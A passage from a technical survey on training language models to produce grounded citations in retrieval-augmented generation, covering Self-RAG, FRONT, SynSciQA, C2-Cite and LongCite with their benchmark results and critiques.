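The weights in the formula can be changed without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on support, citation precision on ASQA rose, but the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely text resembles human writing, fell. They explain that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. The 7B model sometimes beat the 13B model on factual precision because it often wrote shorter answers that stayed closer to the passages.

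A medical service could therefore choose a high support weight and accept stiffer prose, while a writing assistant could choose a low weight and accept weaker support. However, if the model wrongly gives a sentence the "fully supported" token, a higher weight makes the program more likely to choose it.

### What the model inherits from GPT-4

By the time the generator learns to judge support, the judgments have passed through two other models. Asai and colleagues measured the agreement at each step:

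| Token type | GPT-4 and the researchers | Critic and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% |

If the errors at the two steps are independent and never cancel out, the critic's support labels would match the researchers' about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.935). This estimate is rough because the researchers checked only 20 examples of each type, and agreement on 18 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The critic's weaker results for usefulness matter less because it mostly confused ratings of 4 and 5, which people also disagree about.

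Some of the errors may come from the prompt, which tells GPT-4 to answer "fully supported" only if the sentence and part of the passage are almost identical. The worked example that follows breaks this rule. It is labeled "fully supported", but its sentence lists text classification and understanding synonyms among the uses of word embeddings (representations of words as numbers), and the passage mentions neither. GPT-4 had this example in its input when it produced the 11,181 support labels, so it may have learned to overlook one or two unsupported items in a list. The critic would then have learned the same leniency from GPT-4, and the generator from the critic.

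In a small human check of the generator's own tokens, annotators looked at 50 samples of answers to PopQA questions and short biographies, and mostly agreed with the relevance and support tokens. They also judged whether the answers were plausible and supported, but only where Self-RAG had not marked the passage as irrelevant or the answer as unsupported. In that part of the check, they could find bad sentences that the model had approved, but not good ones that it had rejected.

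In one published example, Self-RAG wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had led the private bank Coutts since 2010, then correctly marked the sentence as contradicting its passage, which reports that he stepped down in 2015. A program that applied the strict rule would have removed the sentence.

Other examples show mistakes that the tokens missed:

- Asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris and marked the sentence as fully supported. The passage was about a different book, *Lying*.
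- The model wrote that Constantine's decree of 321 made Sunday the seventh day of the week, and marked this as fully supported. The printed passage mentions the decree, but not that it had this effect.
- In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the first sentence had full support. The next two gave his birthplace as Moscow and made him president of a producers' guild. Both reused the same passage through the "continue" value, and neither carried a support token. The passage contains neither fact.

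The annotators counted the tokens in the Bodrov biography as correct because the first sentence was well supported. Agreement with the tokens can therefore be high even when parts of an answer go unchecked.

The error about *The Lie* also shows a risk of having one model both write and judge. A model that confuses two books when it writes a sentence is likely to confuse them again when it judges that sentence. A separate checker could make the same mistake, but it would have different parameters.

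### Attempts to reproduce the gains

In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) retrained Self-RAG on newer models with the released data. They also trained the same models on the same data without the tokens, and tested the models on 500 questions from each dataset. With Llama 3 8B, Self-RAG showed no clear advantage. It included more of the expected answers on ASQA than ordinary retrieval did (32.3% against 23.8%), but its score for factual precision in biographies was much lower (70.6 against 83.7). The lower precision is troubling because the tokens are meant to help the model support each claim with evidence.

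In tests by Zhang and colleagues with Llama 3 70B, Self-RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 39.6% to 45.2% and the ASQA score from 27.6% to 46.0%, but factual precision in biographies was about the same as with ordinary retrieval (84.0 against 84.8). These results are more mixed than their conclusion that Self-RAG clearly outperformed the other methods. Larger models may be better at judging their own text, though two model sizes are too few to establish this. Zhang and colleagues didn't report citation scores, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original citation results.

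The critic also does worse on specialized text. *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the released critic was unsuitable for labeling biomedical text. The team trained a new critic on 5,000 biomedical examples that GPT-4 had labeled, and used it to build Self-BioRAG, a medical version of Self-RAG.

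Their support prompt has a worked example with much the same flaw as the original. It labels an answer about chest pain "fully supported", although the answer mentions angina and electrocardiograms and the passage only lists symptoms of heart attack and stroke. A critic trained on a new subject can therefore still learn the same leniency.

Jeong and colleagues also measured how much the tokens contributed. Removing them lowered average accuracy on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions, which don't test citations, from 46.5% to 45.2%. Also removing the medical documents, the specialized search tool and the medical training data lowered it to 39.2%. The tokens therefore accounted for 1.3 points of the 7.3-point drop.

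Later systems have also matched or passed Self-RAG without training a model to judge itself. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026), for instance, a Llama-2-7B chat model with better retrieval and no fine-tuning scored 58.6% on questions about rare facts, compared with 54.2% for Self-RAG. However, a newer OpenAI model summarized the retrieved passages for the Llama model.

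### What later systems kept

*Open-RAG* (2024) keeps all four of Self-RAG's token types, but decides whether to search by combining the Retrieve token with the model's confidence. Other researchers have used the original training data to retrain Self-RAG on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes those versions.

Checking evidence partway through an answer has spread more widely than Self-RAG's special tokens. Users can't add tokens to the vocabulary of a closed model, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave Self-RAG out of their tests with GPT-3.5, but a model can make the same judgments in ordinary words. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, describes a common pattern in which a model retrieves passages, drafts part of an answer, judges whether the evidence is good enough and rewrites its search query. According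 to the survey, this depends on the model's ability to criticize itself, and the model can have blind spots or be overconfident. A system can also get stuck rewriting a query that keeps returning the same unhelpful documents.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) treats Self-RAG as an early method of using more computation when answering, because the model writes several candidates for every sentence it keeps.

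Other systems keep the critic separate instead of training the generator to imitate it. In *AbstRAG* (2026), a critic accepts or rejects the retrieved evidence, and a rejection triggers another attempt. Rejections occurred in 2% of cases on one set of scientific claims but 41% on FEVEROUS, another claim-verification dataset, so the amount of extra computation depends heavily on the task.

*Knowing You Don't Know* (2025) trains a 783-million-parameter critic to judge whether a larger model has enough information to answer. The critic sometimes rejected correct answers. When the system could not search, it got fewer questions right than the larger model did on its own.

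## FRONT and SynSciQA: filtering cited answers written by a stronger model

The critic that labeled Self-RAG's training data had learned its judgments from GPT-4. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained a checker on human judgments instead, and used it to filter cited answers from ChatGPT. Their method, FRONT, is a form of distillation in which ChatGPT is the teacher and LLaMA-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, is the student. The student also learns to copy out its evidence before it answers. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who trained LLaMA-2-7B with rewards for correctness and citation.)

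### Two filters for ChatGPT's answers

The questions are real Google queries from AQuAMuSe, a dataset derived from Natural Questions. For each query, a keyword search finds 100 documents in a cleaned collection of web pages, and a language model trained to rank search results picks the best five. ChatGPT then writes a cited answer, guided by instructions and a few examples.

In the first filter, ChatGPT labels whether each of its own answers is informative enough for the reader, and the researchers discard those that aren't. Uninformative answers usually occur because the query made no sense or the search failed.

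The second filter uses a classifier, called a discriminator, to test whether the cited passages support the answer. Huang and colleagues trained it on human judgments that Liu and colleagues had collected about four commercial search engines. Annotators had marked each citation as giving full support, partial support (some of the sentence is missing from the page or contradicted by it) or no support. The discriminator predicts one of these labels, and a program converts the labels to numbers and averages them over the answer. The filter drops answers that score below a threshold. Nearly 8,000 training examples remained after both filters.

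The score is an average with a middle category, so an answer can pass even if one sentence is only partly supported. The labels are noisy, though. Most answers had only one annotator, and when three people judged the same 250 answers, pairs of them agreed on the hardest judgments a little over 82% of the time.

The same data suggests why FRONT needs the first filter as well. Among the four search engines, those that copied more closely from web pages had more accurate citations, and those with more accurate citations seemed less useful to the annotators. Four engines is a small sample, but copying also raised automatic citation scores in Gao and colleagues' test.

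### Quoting before answering

ChatGPT's answers cite whole passages. To make the evidence more precise, Huang and colleagues then had ChatGPT extract the words in those passages that support each statement. The student learns to write these quotations first, each with its passage number, and then the cited answer, with a marker opening each part.

One published example asks why bagels have holes:

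| Passage | Words quoted from it | Sentence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, on how bakers make bagels | "ensures that it bakes evenly" | The hole helps the bagel bake evenly by letting heat circulate around a greater surface area (cites 1 and 3). |
| 3, on the ring shape | "allows heat to circulate around" | the same sentence |
| 2, on the hole's original purpose | "allow for easier handing prior" | The hole also made bagels easier to handle and transport (cites 2). |

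The first sentence combines two sources, which AGREE and Self-RAG don't allow. The quotations also show a reader what to check. Here, the reader would find that they mention neither the greater surface area nor the transport, although the full passages may.

A language model writes each word in light of everything before it, so quotations at the start should steer the answer toward the evidence. In symbols, the student learns to maximize

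P(quotations, answer | question, passages) = P(quotations | question, passages) × P(answer | quotations, question, passages).

After this stage, the student sometimes wrote answers that didn't match its quotations. FRONT therefore adds a round of preference optimization on pairs of answers, both written after the same quotations. The preferred answer is ChatGPT's filtered one, and the rejected answer comes from LLaMA-2-7B with few-shot prompting. For the bagel question, the rejected answer attributes the hole to looks and texture.

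Since the quotations are identical in each pair, the first factor in the formula cancels out of the training objective. This step therefore directly trains the student only to write answers from given quotations, not to choose better quotations. The rejected answers are also worse in other ways because they come from a weaker model, so the student may be learning to avoid that model's general faults as well as its inconsistencies.

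*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, 2024) presents a similar method in which a model selects segments of the sources and then writes from them. Its citations were more concise than those of the methods it was compared with, and people needed much less time to check the facts.

### What the filters, quotations and preferences added

Huang and colleagues tested FRONT on ALCE, with TRUE as the scorer. The table gives citation F1 in percent.

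| Model and training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, few-shot prompting | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, few-shot prompting | 17.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on the filtered answers | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 | 42.7 |
| The same, with quotations first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 45.4 |
| The same, with quotations and preferences (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 | 51.8 |
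| LLaMA-2-13B, FRONT | 76.0 | 59.8 | 25.1 | 53.6 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 14.21%, is the mean of the 7B model's relative gains over ChatGPT on the three datasets. In percentage points, the average gain is about 5.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered answers produced most of the improvement over prompting, 33 points on average. Quotations added 2.7 points and preference optimization 6.4, and the 7B student passed its teacher's average only after preference optimization. In the 13B model, preference optimization again added more than quotations, but the version with quotations alone had already passed ChatGPT (48.2% against 46.6%). No version in this comparison used preference optimization without quotations, so it might have helped a model that never quotes just as much.

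Models trained on the filtered answers cited noticeably better than models trained on the larger unfiltered set, but the comparison tested both filters together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. In another test on ELI5, a model that wrote its own quotations scored slightly higher than one that received ChatGPT's quotations in its input (46.2% against 44.4%).

As with Self-RAG, TRUE scored the results but was not used in training. FRONT's ELI5 answers also scored higher than those of the version without preferences on a separate automatic measure of factual consistency.

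FRONT-7B did about as well as ChatGPT on ASQA, but its answers were less complete on two other datasets. It included 9.2% of the expected claims on ELI5, against 12.5% for ChatGPT, and its recall on QAMPARI was 11.5%, against 20.3%. Huang and colleagues point out that QAMPARI's lists look very different from the training answers.

The human evaluation covered only the quotations. Four annotators checked the quotations in 50 answers from each dataset and found that 94% on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the cited passage. They rated the quotations' helpfulness between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5. About 7% of the quotations that ChatGPT extracted for training were fabricated or had the wrong passage number. A program could find most such errors by searching the cited passage for the quoted words.

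Checking whether a genuine quotation supports the sentence that cites it is harder. Huang and colleagues present one answer as accurately cited. The question was why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella when a sweet called Cookie Dough Bites is safe. The answer quotes advice that people making cookies should use pasteurized egg products, and cites it for the claim that Cookie Dough Bites contain them, although the quotation doesn't mention Cookie Dough Bites.

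### Answering without evidence

The filter for informative answers probably tends to remove refusals, because a reply that the passages don't answer the question gives the reader little information. The student would then train on few examples of refusing.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, retrained FRONT on nine models and found that most of them answered almost every question. With Llama-3-8B, FRONT answered 99% of the ASQA questions and all of the QAMPARI questions. They counted a question as unanswerable if the passages supported none of the expected claims, which was the case for 36% of the ASQA questions and 71% of the QAMPARI questions.

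Song and colleagues' own method, Trust-Align, trains on 19,000 preference pairs, some of which favor a refusal. Llama-3-8B trained this way answered 56% of the ASQA questions. When they removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the same model answered every ASQA question, which supports the idea that FRONT's students lack examples of refusing. Training on refusals can also make a model refuse too often. On ExpertQA, which wasn't in Trust-Align's training data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 7% of the questions, although, judging by the published scores, the passages could answer about 31%.

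### SynSciQA and its two filters

SynSciQA, a dataset that Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, created, includes questions with no relevant sources by design. Its sources are synthetic too:

1. GPT-4 lists more than 100 scientific topics and writes 25 questions on each.
2. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes three paragraphs that help to answer each question, with an invented author, year and page number.
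3. A program combines up to three of these relevant sources with three to six irrelevant ones from other topics.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answers the question from this mixture. Every sentence must end with exactly one citation, and if no source helps, the answer should admit it.

GPT-3.5 produced about three quarters of the data. The result was 2,143 training examples, plus a test set on different topics.

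Each source was generated for a known question, so the first filter doesn't need an attribution checker. An answer passes if it cites at least one source and no irrelevant ones, or if it cites nothing when there were no relevant sources. This removed 757 answers, about a third of those the teachers wrote, and left 1,386, called SynSciQA+.

The second filter scores each answer for attributability, a stricter form of citation recall. A sentence counts as supported only if its citation has the right format and two entailment models both judge that the source supports it. Answers with citations pass only if every sentence does. Just 669 examples remained, called SynSciQA++. This is much stricter than FRONT's average, which lets good sentences make up for weak ones, and it favors short answers:

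| Dataset | Examples | Sentences per answer | Different sources cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 2,143 | 4.28 | 1.93 |
| SynSciQA+ | 1,386 | 4.20 | 1.65 |
| SynSciQA++ | 669 | 3.87 | 1.62 |

The student models learned to write similarly short answers. On questions from search engines, Llama's answers averaged 2.1 sentences after training on SynSciQA++ and 2.8 after training on the unfiltered data. Schimanski and colleagues argue that a longer answer isn't necessarily more helpful, but they largely didn't measure helpfulness.

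To check the second filter, pairs of researchers read 300 sentences from SynSciQA++ with their sources. They agreed that the source supported the sentence for 94% of the sentences and didn't for 2%, and they disagreed on the rest. In one error, the answer named the mouth, esophagus, stomach and intestines as the main organs of the digestive system, but the source also included the liver, gallbladder and pancreas. The check covers only answers that the filter kept, so it doesn't show how many good answers the filter discarded.

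### Quality against quantity

Schimanski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat and Zephyr-7B on each version. They also trained on random samples of SynSciQA and SynSciQA+, each the same size as SynSciQA++, to separate the effect of data quality from that of data quantity.

When the datasets were the same size, training on cleaner data produced better citations. In one comparison, attributability ranged from 78% to 82% over five passes through SynSciQA++, and from 48% to 62% with the unfiltered sample. The first filter significantly improved both the choice of sources and attributability. The second further improved attributability but not the choice of sources, as expected from what it removes. Using the full datasets instead of the samples made no significant difference.

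They also tested the models on three kinds of unfamiliar material: questions from Liu and colleagues' search-engine data, questions about companies' sustainability reports, and climate questions with extracts from scientific assessments. Fine-tuning helped on all three. After training on SynSciQA++, the models matched or beat GPT-4 on the synthetic test and the search-engine questions, and were comparable to GPT-3.5 on the other two sets, although GPT-3.5 scored only 19% for attributability on the climate questions. Scores on the synthetic test correlated strongly with scores on the other sets (0.91 to 0.99), so researchers could use synthetic questions to decide when to stop training.

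The evidence for quality over quantity is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests treat the scores after each of the five passes as separate observations, although all five come from the same training run. The same two entailment models also filter the data and compute attributability, which could bias the scores toward the filtered data. Human and automatic scores correlated at 0.82, but this was across averages for systems of very different quality, which would hide a modest bias. The evidence for the first filter is stronger because the program can identify the relevant sources without a model.

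The largest dataset was also only about three times the size of the smallest. Huang and colleagues trained FRONT on 2,000 to 8,000 filtered examples and found that citations kept improving as the data grew. So filtering may be worthwhile even when it removes two thirds of a small dataset, but more data of the same quality can still help.

### C2-Cite: giving the citation marker a meaning

FRONT and SynSciQA both try to improve citations by improving the training text. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, changed how the model represents the citation marker itself. A model normally learns one general representation of the number 1, whatever passage 1 contains. C2-Cite gives each passage its own marker, whose embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) is the average over the passage's N tokens:

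cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) ÷ N.

When the model writes an answer, a small classifier judges whether the next item should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the system converts the model's current internal state into a vector z, compares it with every passage's embedding and turns the results into probabilities:

p = softmax(Cz),

where the rows of C are the passage embeddings c₁, c₂ and so on. The model can therefore cite only passages that exist. A further training term makes later words pay more attention to recent citations. An average loses the order of the words, so it presumably reflects a passage's subject better than its exact claims.

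Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on SynSciQA data with and without this mechanism and compared the results with FRONT. The figures are percentages averaged over ALCE's three datasets.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| SynSciQA | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| FRONT | 50.3 | 20.7 |
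| C2-Cite with SynSciQA | 44.8 | 23.9 |
| C2-Cite with SynSciQA++ | 53.2 | 24.3 |

C2-Cite's best version beat FRONT by a relative 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in correctness, or about 3 and 4 percentage points. The largest relative gain in correctness was on QAMPARI, where FRONT is weak.

The table confirms that cleaner SynSciQA data gives better citations. But ordinary fine-tuning on even the cleanest version left citation F1 slightly below the untrained model's, which conflicts with Schimanski and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning always helped. Possible reasons are that Llama-3-8B is a stronger starting point than the models they used, and that ALCE accepts several citations per sentence while SynSciQA allows one. With the new mechanism, the same data gave a score 20 points higher. When Yu and colleagues replaced only C2-Cite's marker embeddings with ordinary ones, the average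 fell from 53.2% to 37.8%, so the passage-based embeddings account for much of the gain.

Better citations didn't always come with more correct answers. FRONT's citation F1 was 15 points higher than that of simple prompting, but its answers were slightly less correct on average. On QAMPARI, the prompted model had the highest correctness score (18.6%, against 13.8% for the best C2-Cite model and 9.5% for FRONT). Yu and colleagues also trained a model on SynSciQA++ with the citations removed, and it answered more correctly than the one trained with them. They suggest that citation markers disrupt the patterns a model learned from ordinary text and draw its attention away from the content. The comparison supports the idea that learning to cite itself makes answers less correct, beyond any effect of the short, cautious answers that the filters tend to keep.

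## LongCite: writing the answer first and locating the evidence afterwards

In *LONGCITE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had a model write an ordinary answer first and look for the evidence afterwards, so that their training data would not suffer a loss of correctness like the one Yu and colleagues found. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who retrained Self-RAG.) The method is for long documents of up to 128,000 tokens, where a citation has to direct the reader to a few sentences among thousands.

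### From a document to a cited answer

The pipeline, Coarse to Fine, has four steps:

1. GLM-4, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reads a document and proposes five questions. A program picks one at random, and GLM-4 answers it from the whole document, without citations.
2. The program cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to search for similar chunks. GLM-4 receives the results, divides the answer into statements and marks the chunks that support each one.
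3. GLM-4 goes through the cited chunks and narrows each to a span of sentences, such as 6 to 8. It can also reply that a chunk contains nothing relevant.
4. The program discards the answer if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation.

To vary the questions, the prompt in step 1 asks at random for general questions, summaries, extraction of facts or reasoning over several parts of the text. In step 2, the number of chunks kept for each sentence depends on n, the number of sentences in the answer:

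chunks per sentence = min(10, (40 + n − 1) ÷ n), rounded down.

An eight-sentence answer therefore gets 40 chunks, five per sentence, and a two-sentence answer gets 20. GLM-4 adds citations to all the statements in one pass. This takes fewer model calls than handling them one by one, and according to Zhang and colleagues it also finds more of the evidence, because the statements are closely related.

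Suppose the document is a long book about Paris, and one statement in the answer is "The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1930." The relevant passage, with invented numbering, might be:

| Sentence | Text | Chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | The tower opened to the public in May 1889. | 57 |
| 213 | It took the height record from the Washington Monument. | 57 |
| 214 | It kept that record for 41 years, until the Chrysler Building passed it in 1930. | starts in 57, ends in 58 |
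| 215 | The city had planned to take it down after 20 years. | 58 |

In step 2, GLM-4 cites chunk 57, which breaks off before the date. Step 3 fixes this by joining chunks 56, 57 and 58, removing any incomplete sentences at the ends and numbering the rest from 0. GLM-4 then answers "7-8". If sentence 0 is sentence 206 of the book, the program converts this answer to sentences 213 to 214. The citation is now two complete sentences that contain the date, although a reader still has to work out what "it" refers to.

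### A filter that counts citations

The filter in step 4 doesn't test whether the citations support the answer. An answer would pass even if all its citations pointed to irrelevant sentences, or if eight of its ten statements had no citation. Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer with very few citations relies on what the model learned in training, which often leads to fabrication. The closest step to a test of support is step 3, where GLM-4 can reject a chunk that it cited in step 2. The same model therefore writes the answer, cites the evidence and checks the citations.

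LongCite started with 50,000 documents from GLM-4's training text, mostly in English and Chinese, including books, encyclopedias, academic papers and code. The final dataset, LongCite-45k, has 44,600 examples, so only about 11% were lost. SynSciQA's two filters, which do test the citations, removed more than two thirds of the examples.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on this data, mixed with 76,000 general conversations to preserve the models' other skills. The resulting models, LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B, write each statement and its citation in one pass, even though the pipeline produced the answers and citations separately.

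### LongBench-Cite

To test the models, Zhang and colleagues assembled a benchmark called LongBench-Cite from existing datasets. It has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese:

- MultiFieldQA asks about single documents from various fields.
- HotpotQA and DuReader require information from several documents.
- GovReport asks for summaries of government reports.
- LongBench-Chat has 50 realistic requests about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

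GPT-4o scores the citations, using different rules from ALCE's. A statement has a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether its citations support it fully, partly or not at all. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least part of the statement. Introductions, transitions and summaries get full recall without a citation. The benchmark also reports citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited passage, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the whole document every time. GPT-4o scores correctness separately by comparing the answer with a reference answer.

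### Why the answer comes first

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4 to compare their pipeline with other ways of producing citations. They left out the final filter, and also the first step, because the benchmark supplies the questions. The last column shows how correct the answers were relative to GLM-4's answers without citations.

| Method | Citation F1 | Citation length | Relative correctness |
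|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and cite together, from the whole document | 65.4 | 169 | 95% |
| Answer and cite together, from retrieved chunks | 72.5 | 128 | 87% |
| Answer and cite together, from retrieved sentences | 79.1 | 48 | 79% |
| Answer first, then cite from the whole document | 57.3 | 147 | 100% |
| Answer first, then cite from retrieved chunks | 63.8 | 128 | 100% |
| Answer first, then cite from retrieved sentences | 62.8 | 48 | 100% |
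| Coarse to Fine | 65.8 | 89 | 100% |

The methods that answer first keep 100% of the correctness because GLM-4 adds the citations without changing the answers. Methods that answer and cite at the same time change the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for citations is too unlike the examples that taught the model to answer questions. Retrieval lowers correctness further because the model reads only the retrieved parts of the document. The method with the highest citation F1 did especially badly on GovReport, where its summaries scored 29.0 for correctness, compared with 65.9 for ordinary ones. A summary of a few retrieved sentences is easy to cite accurately, but it leaves out most of the report.

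The method with the highest citation F1 produced the least correct answers in the table, so choosing by that score alone would have meant training the models on those answers. Among the methods that leave the answer unchanged, Coarse to Fine had the highest citation F1. It did much better than Gao and colleagues' method of adding citations to ChatGPT's finished answers, partly because GLM-4 had read the document before answering, so the document usually contained the evidence.

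### Results

| Model | Citation F1 | Citation length | Correctness with citations | Correctness without citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4 with Coarse to Fine | 65.8 | 89 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 | 67.6 |
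| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 | 70.4 | 65.6 |

Both LongCite models had a higher citation F1 than the much larger commercial models of 2024, and their citations were shorter. GPT-4o's citations averaged about six sentences, compared with two or three for LongCite-8B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial models' relatively good results on GovReport to their longer citations, since a longer passage is more likely to contain some support.

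Zhang and colleagues confirmed the ranking on LongBench-Chat by marking 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand, with the models' names hidden. Citation F1 was 82.6 for LongCite-8B, 75.8 for LongCite-9B and 60.2 for GLM-4. GPT-4o's scores for the same answers were lower (67.4, 63.6 and 47.1), partly because many cited passages contained pronouns such as "he" without showing who was meant. GPT-4o agreed with the human marks more often than TRUE did.

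For the LongCite models, the last column of the table shows the scores of separate models trained on the same questions and answers without citations. Training with citations raised correctness by 4.1 points for the 8B model and 4.8 for the 9B. Yu and colleagues found the opposite with SynSciQA.

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers by hand and give two explanations. The first is that learning to cite helps the model find evidence and avoid fabrication. For example, when asked whether Duke Energy and Affiliated Managers Group are both based in Massachusetts, the model trained without citations listed Affiliated Managers Group's offices for both companies. LongCite-9B correctly placed Duke Energy in North Carolina and cited one sentence for each company. The second explanation is that the sentence numbers help the model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered, so that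 it doesn't summarize only the beginning.

A published example of the second effect is less convincing. LongCite-9B's summary of a report on the US Department of Homeland Security is more detailed than that of the model trained without citations, but it contains an error. According to the summary, 10 of the 28 programs reviewed were on track and "the remaining 14" were not. The other model gave the total as 24, which is the sum of 10 and 14.

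The size of the gain is also uncertain. When Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) reran LongCite-8B for *SelfCite*, it scored 69.6 on correctness, only 2.0 points above the version trained without citations. If the gain is real, it may differ from Yu and colleagues' result because of the length of the documents. Finding the right sentence is a large part of answering from a long report, but a much smaller part when the model has only a few short passages.

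### What mattered in the training data

Zhang and colleagues retrained the 9B model on other versions of the data and tested it on LongBench-Chat:

| Training data | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-45k | 57.6 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| The same, without the filter | 57.4 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Citations to scattered sentences | 50.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
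| The same answers, without citations | 7.6 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 57.4 |

The model trained without citations usually left them out or put them in the wrong format, even with one worked example in its prompt. Training on long documents therefore doesn't teach a model to cite them.

Removing the filter, which discards answers with too few citations, lowered F1 by only 2.4 points, a small difference on 50 questions. The drop came from precision. Recall hardly changed, although one might expect the filter to teach the model to cite more often.

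The scattered citations came from the method that retrieves individual sentences for a finished answer. On LongBench-Chat, that method scored only 2.7 points below Coarse to Fine, but the model trained on its data scored 13.5 points below the one trained on Coarse to Fine data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the method produces long lists of unconnected numbers, such as 3, 7 and 15, which are hard for a model to learn to predict. Coarse to Fine cites continuous spans instead. Methods with similar citation scores can therefore produce training data of very different quality.

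### How the student beat the pipeline

LongCite-8B's citation F1 of 72.0 is 6.2 points above that of the pipeline that made its training data. Almost all of this lead comes from three datasets: MultiFieldQA (15.2 points), HotpotQA (9.7) and DuReader (5.7). On the other two, the model and the pipeline scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues call the result surprising and take it as a sign of "a potential for continuous self-improvement". They don't explain how it happened, but their other experiments suggest some reasons.

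The student may benefit from citing as it writes, because it can make statements that it can support, whereas the pipeline has to find evidence for a fixed answer. When GLM-4 worked from the whole document, it scored 8.1 points higher citing as it wrote than citing afterwards, a larger difference than the student's entire lead.

The student also reads the whole document when it cites, while the pipeline's citation step gets only the chunks that the search found. If the search misses evidence, the training example contains a statement with no citation. If such mistakes don't follow a pattern, a model trained on 44,600 examples can learn what the good citations have in common without learning the mistakes, but it would still learn any error that GLM-4 makes consistently.

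The team scored the pipeline without the filter, but leaving the filter out when preparing the training data made little difference, so it can explain little of the lead.

LongCite-8B beat its teacher, GLM-4, on citations but not on correctness. It scored 71.7 for correctness, against 77.2 for GLM-4's ordinary answers, which the pipeline kept. Some of the improvement in citations may therefore come from simpler answers that are easier to support.

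### Later results

Chuang and colleagues measured a citation F1 of 73.8 for LongCite-8B and raised it to between 77.9 and 79.1 by training it further with a reward that the model computes itself. Anthropic's citation service, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, reached 81.3.

Citations can also be added afterwards in actual use, without training a student model to write both the answer and the citations. IBM's *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on synthetic citations, that adds citations to other models' answers. The researchers gave it answers by Llama-3.1-70B and compared its citations with Llama's own. On the English part of LongBench-Cite, its F1 was higher on all four datasets, for example 65.4 against 30.2 on HotpotQA. On ALCE's ELI5 questions, where citations refer to whole passages, the two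 were nearly equal (59.8 and 59.7). The small model therefore seems to be better specifically at locating exact sentences.

*REFACT* (2026) reverses LongCite's order by having the model restate facts from the document, with citations, before it answers. Training rewards restatements that are sufficient to answer the question. The paper reports better answers and citations on long documents.

An independent test was much less favorable to LongCite. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 3,000 questions, each with ten retrieved passages, and rated the models' citations from 0 to 1. The two LongCite models came last with 0.56 each, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. They left about 45% of their statements uncited. Both scored about 0.84 when only cited statements were counted, so the main problem was missing citations.

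Xu and colleagues suspect that LongBench-Cite overrates long answers because statements that need no citation get full marks. Suppose five of an answer's ten statements need citations, and three of those have good ones. Recall on LongBench-Cite would be 80%, but recall among the statements that need citations would be 60%. *CiteEval* leaves out statements that need no citation. Its questions also come with short passages, unlike most of LongCite's training data, so LongCite's models may have done badly partly because the task was unfamiliar.

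### How much text a citation should cover

LongCite assumes that shorter citations are better because readers can check them faster. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how short citations affect the model. They gave four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters the English questions from LongBench-Cite, with each document divided into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models always received the full document, so only the size of the citable unit changed.

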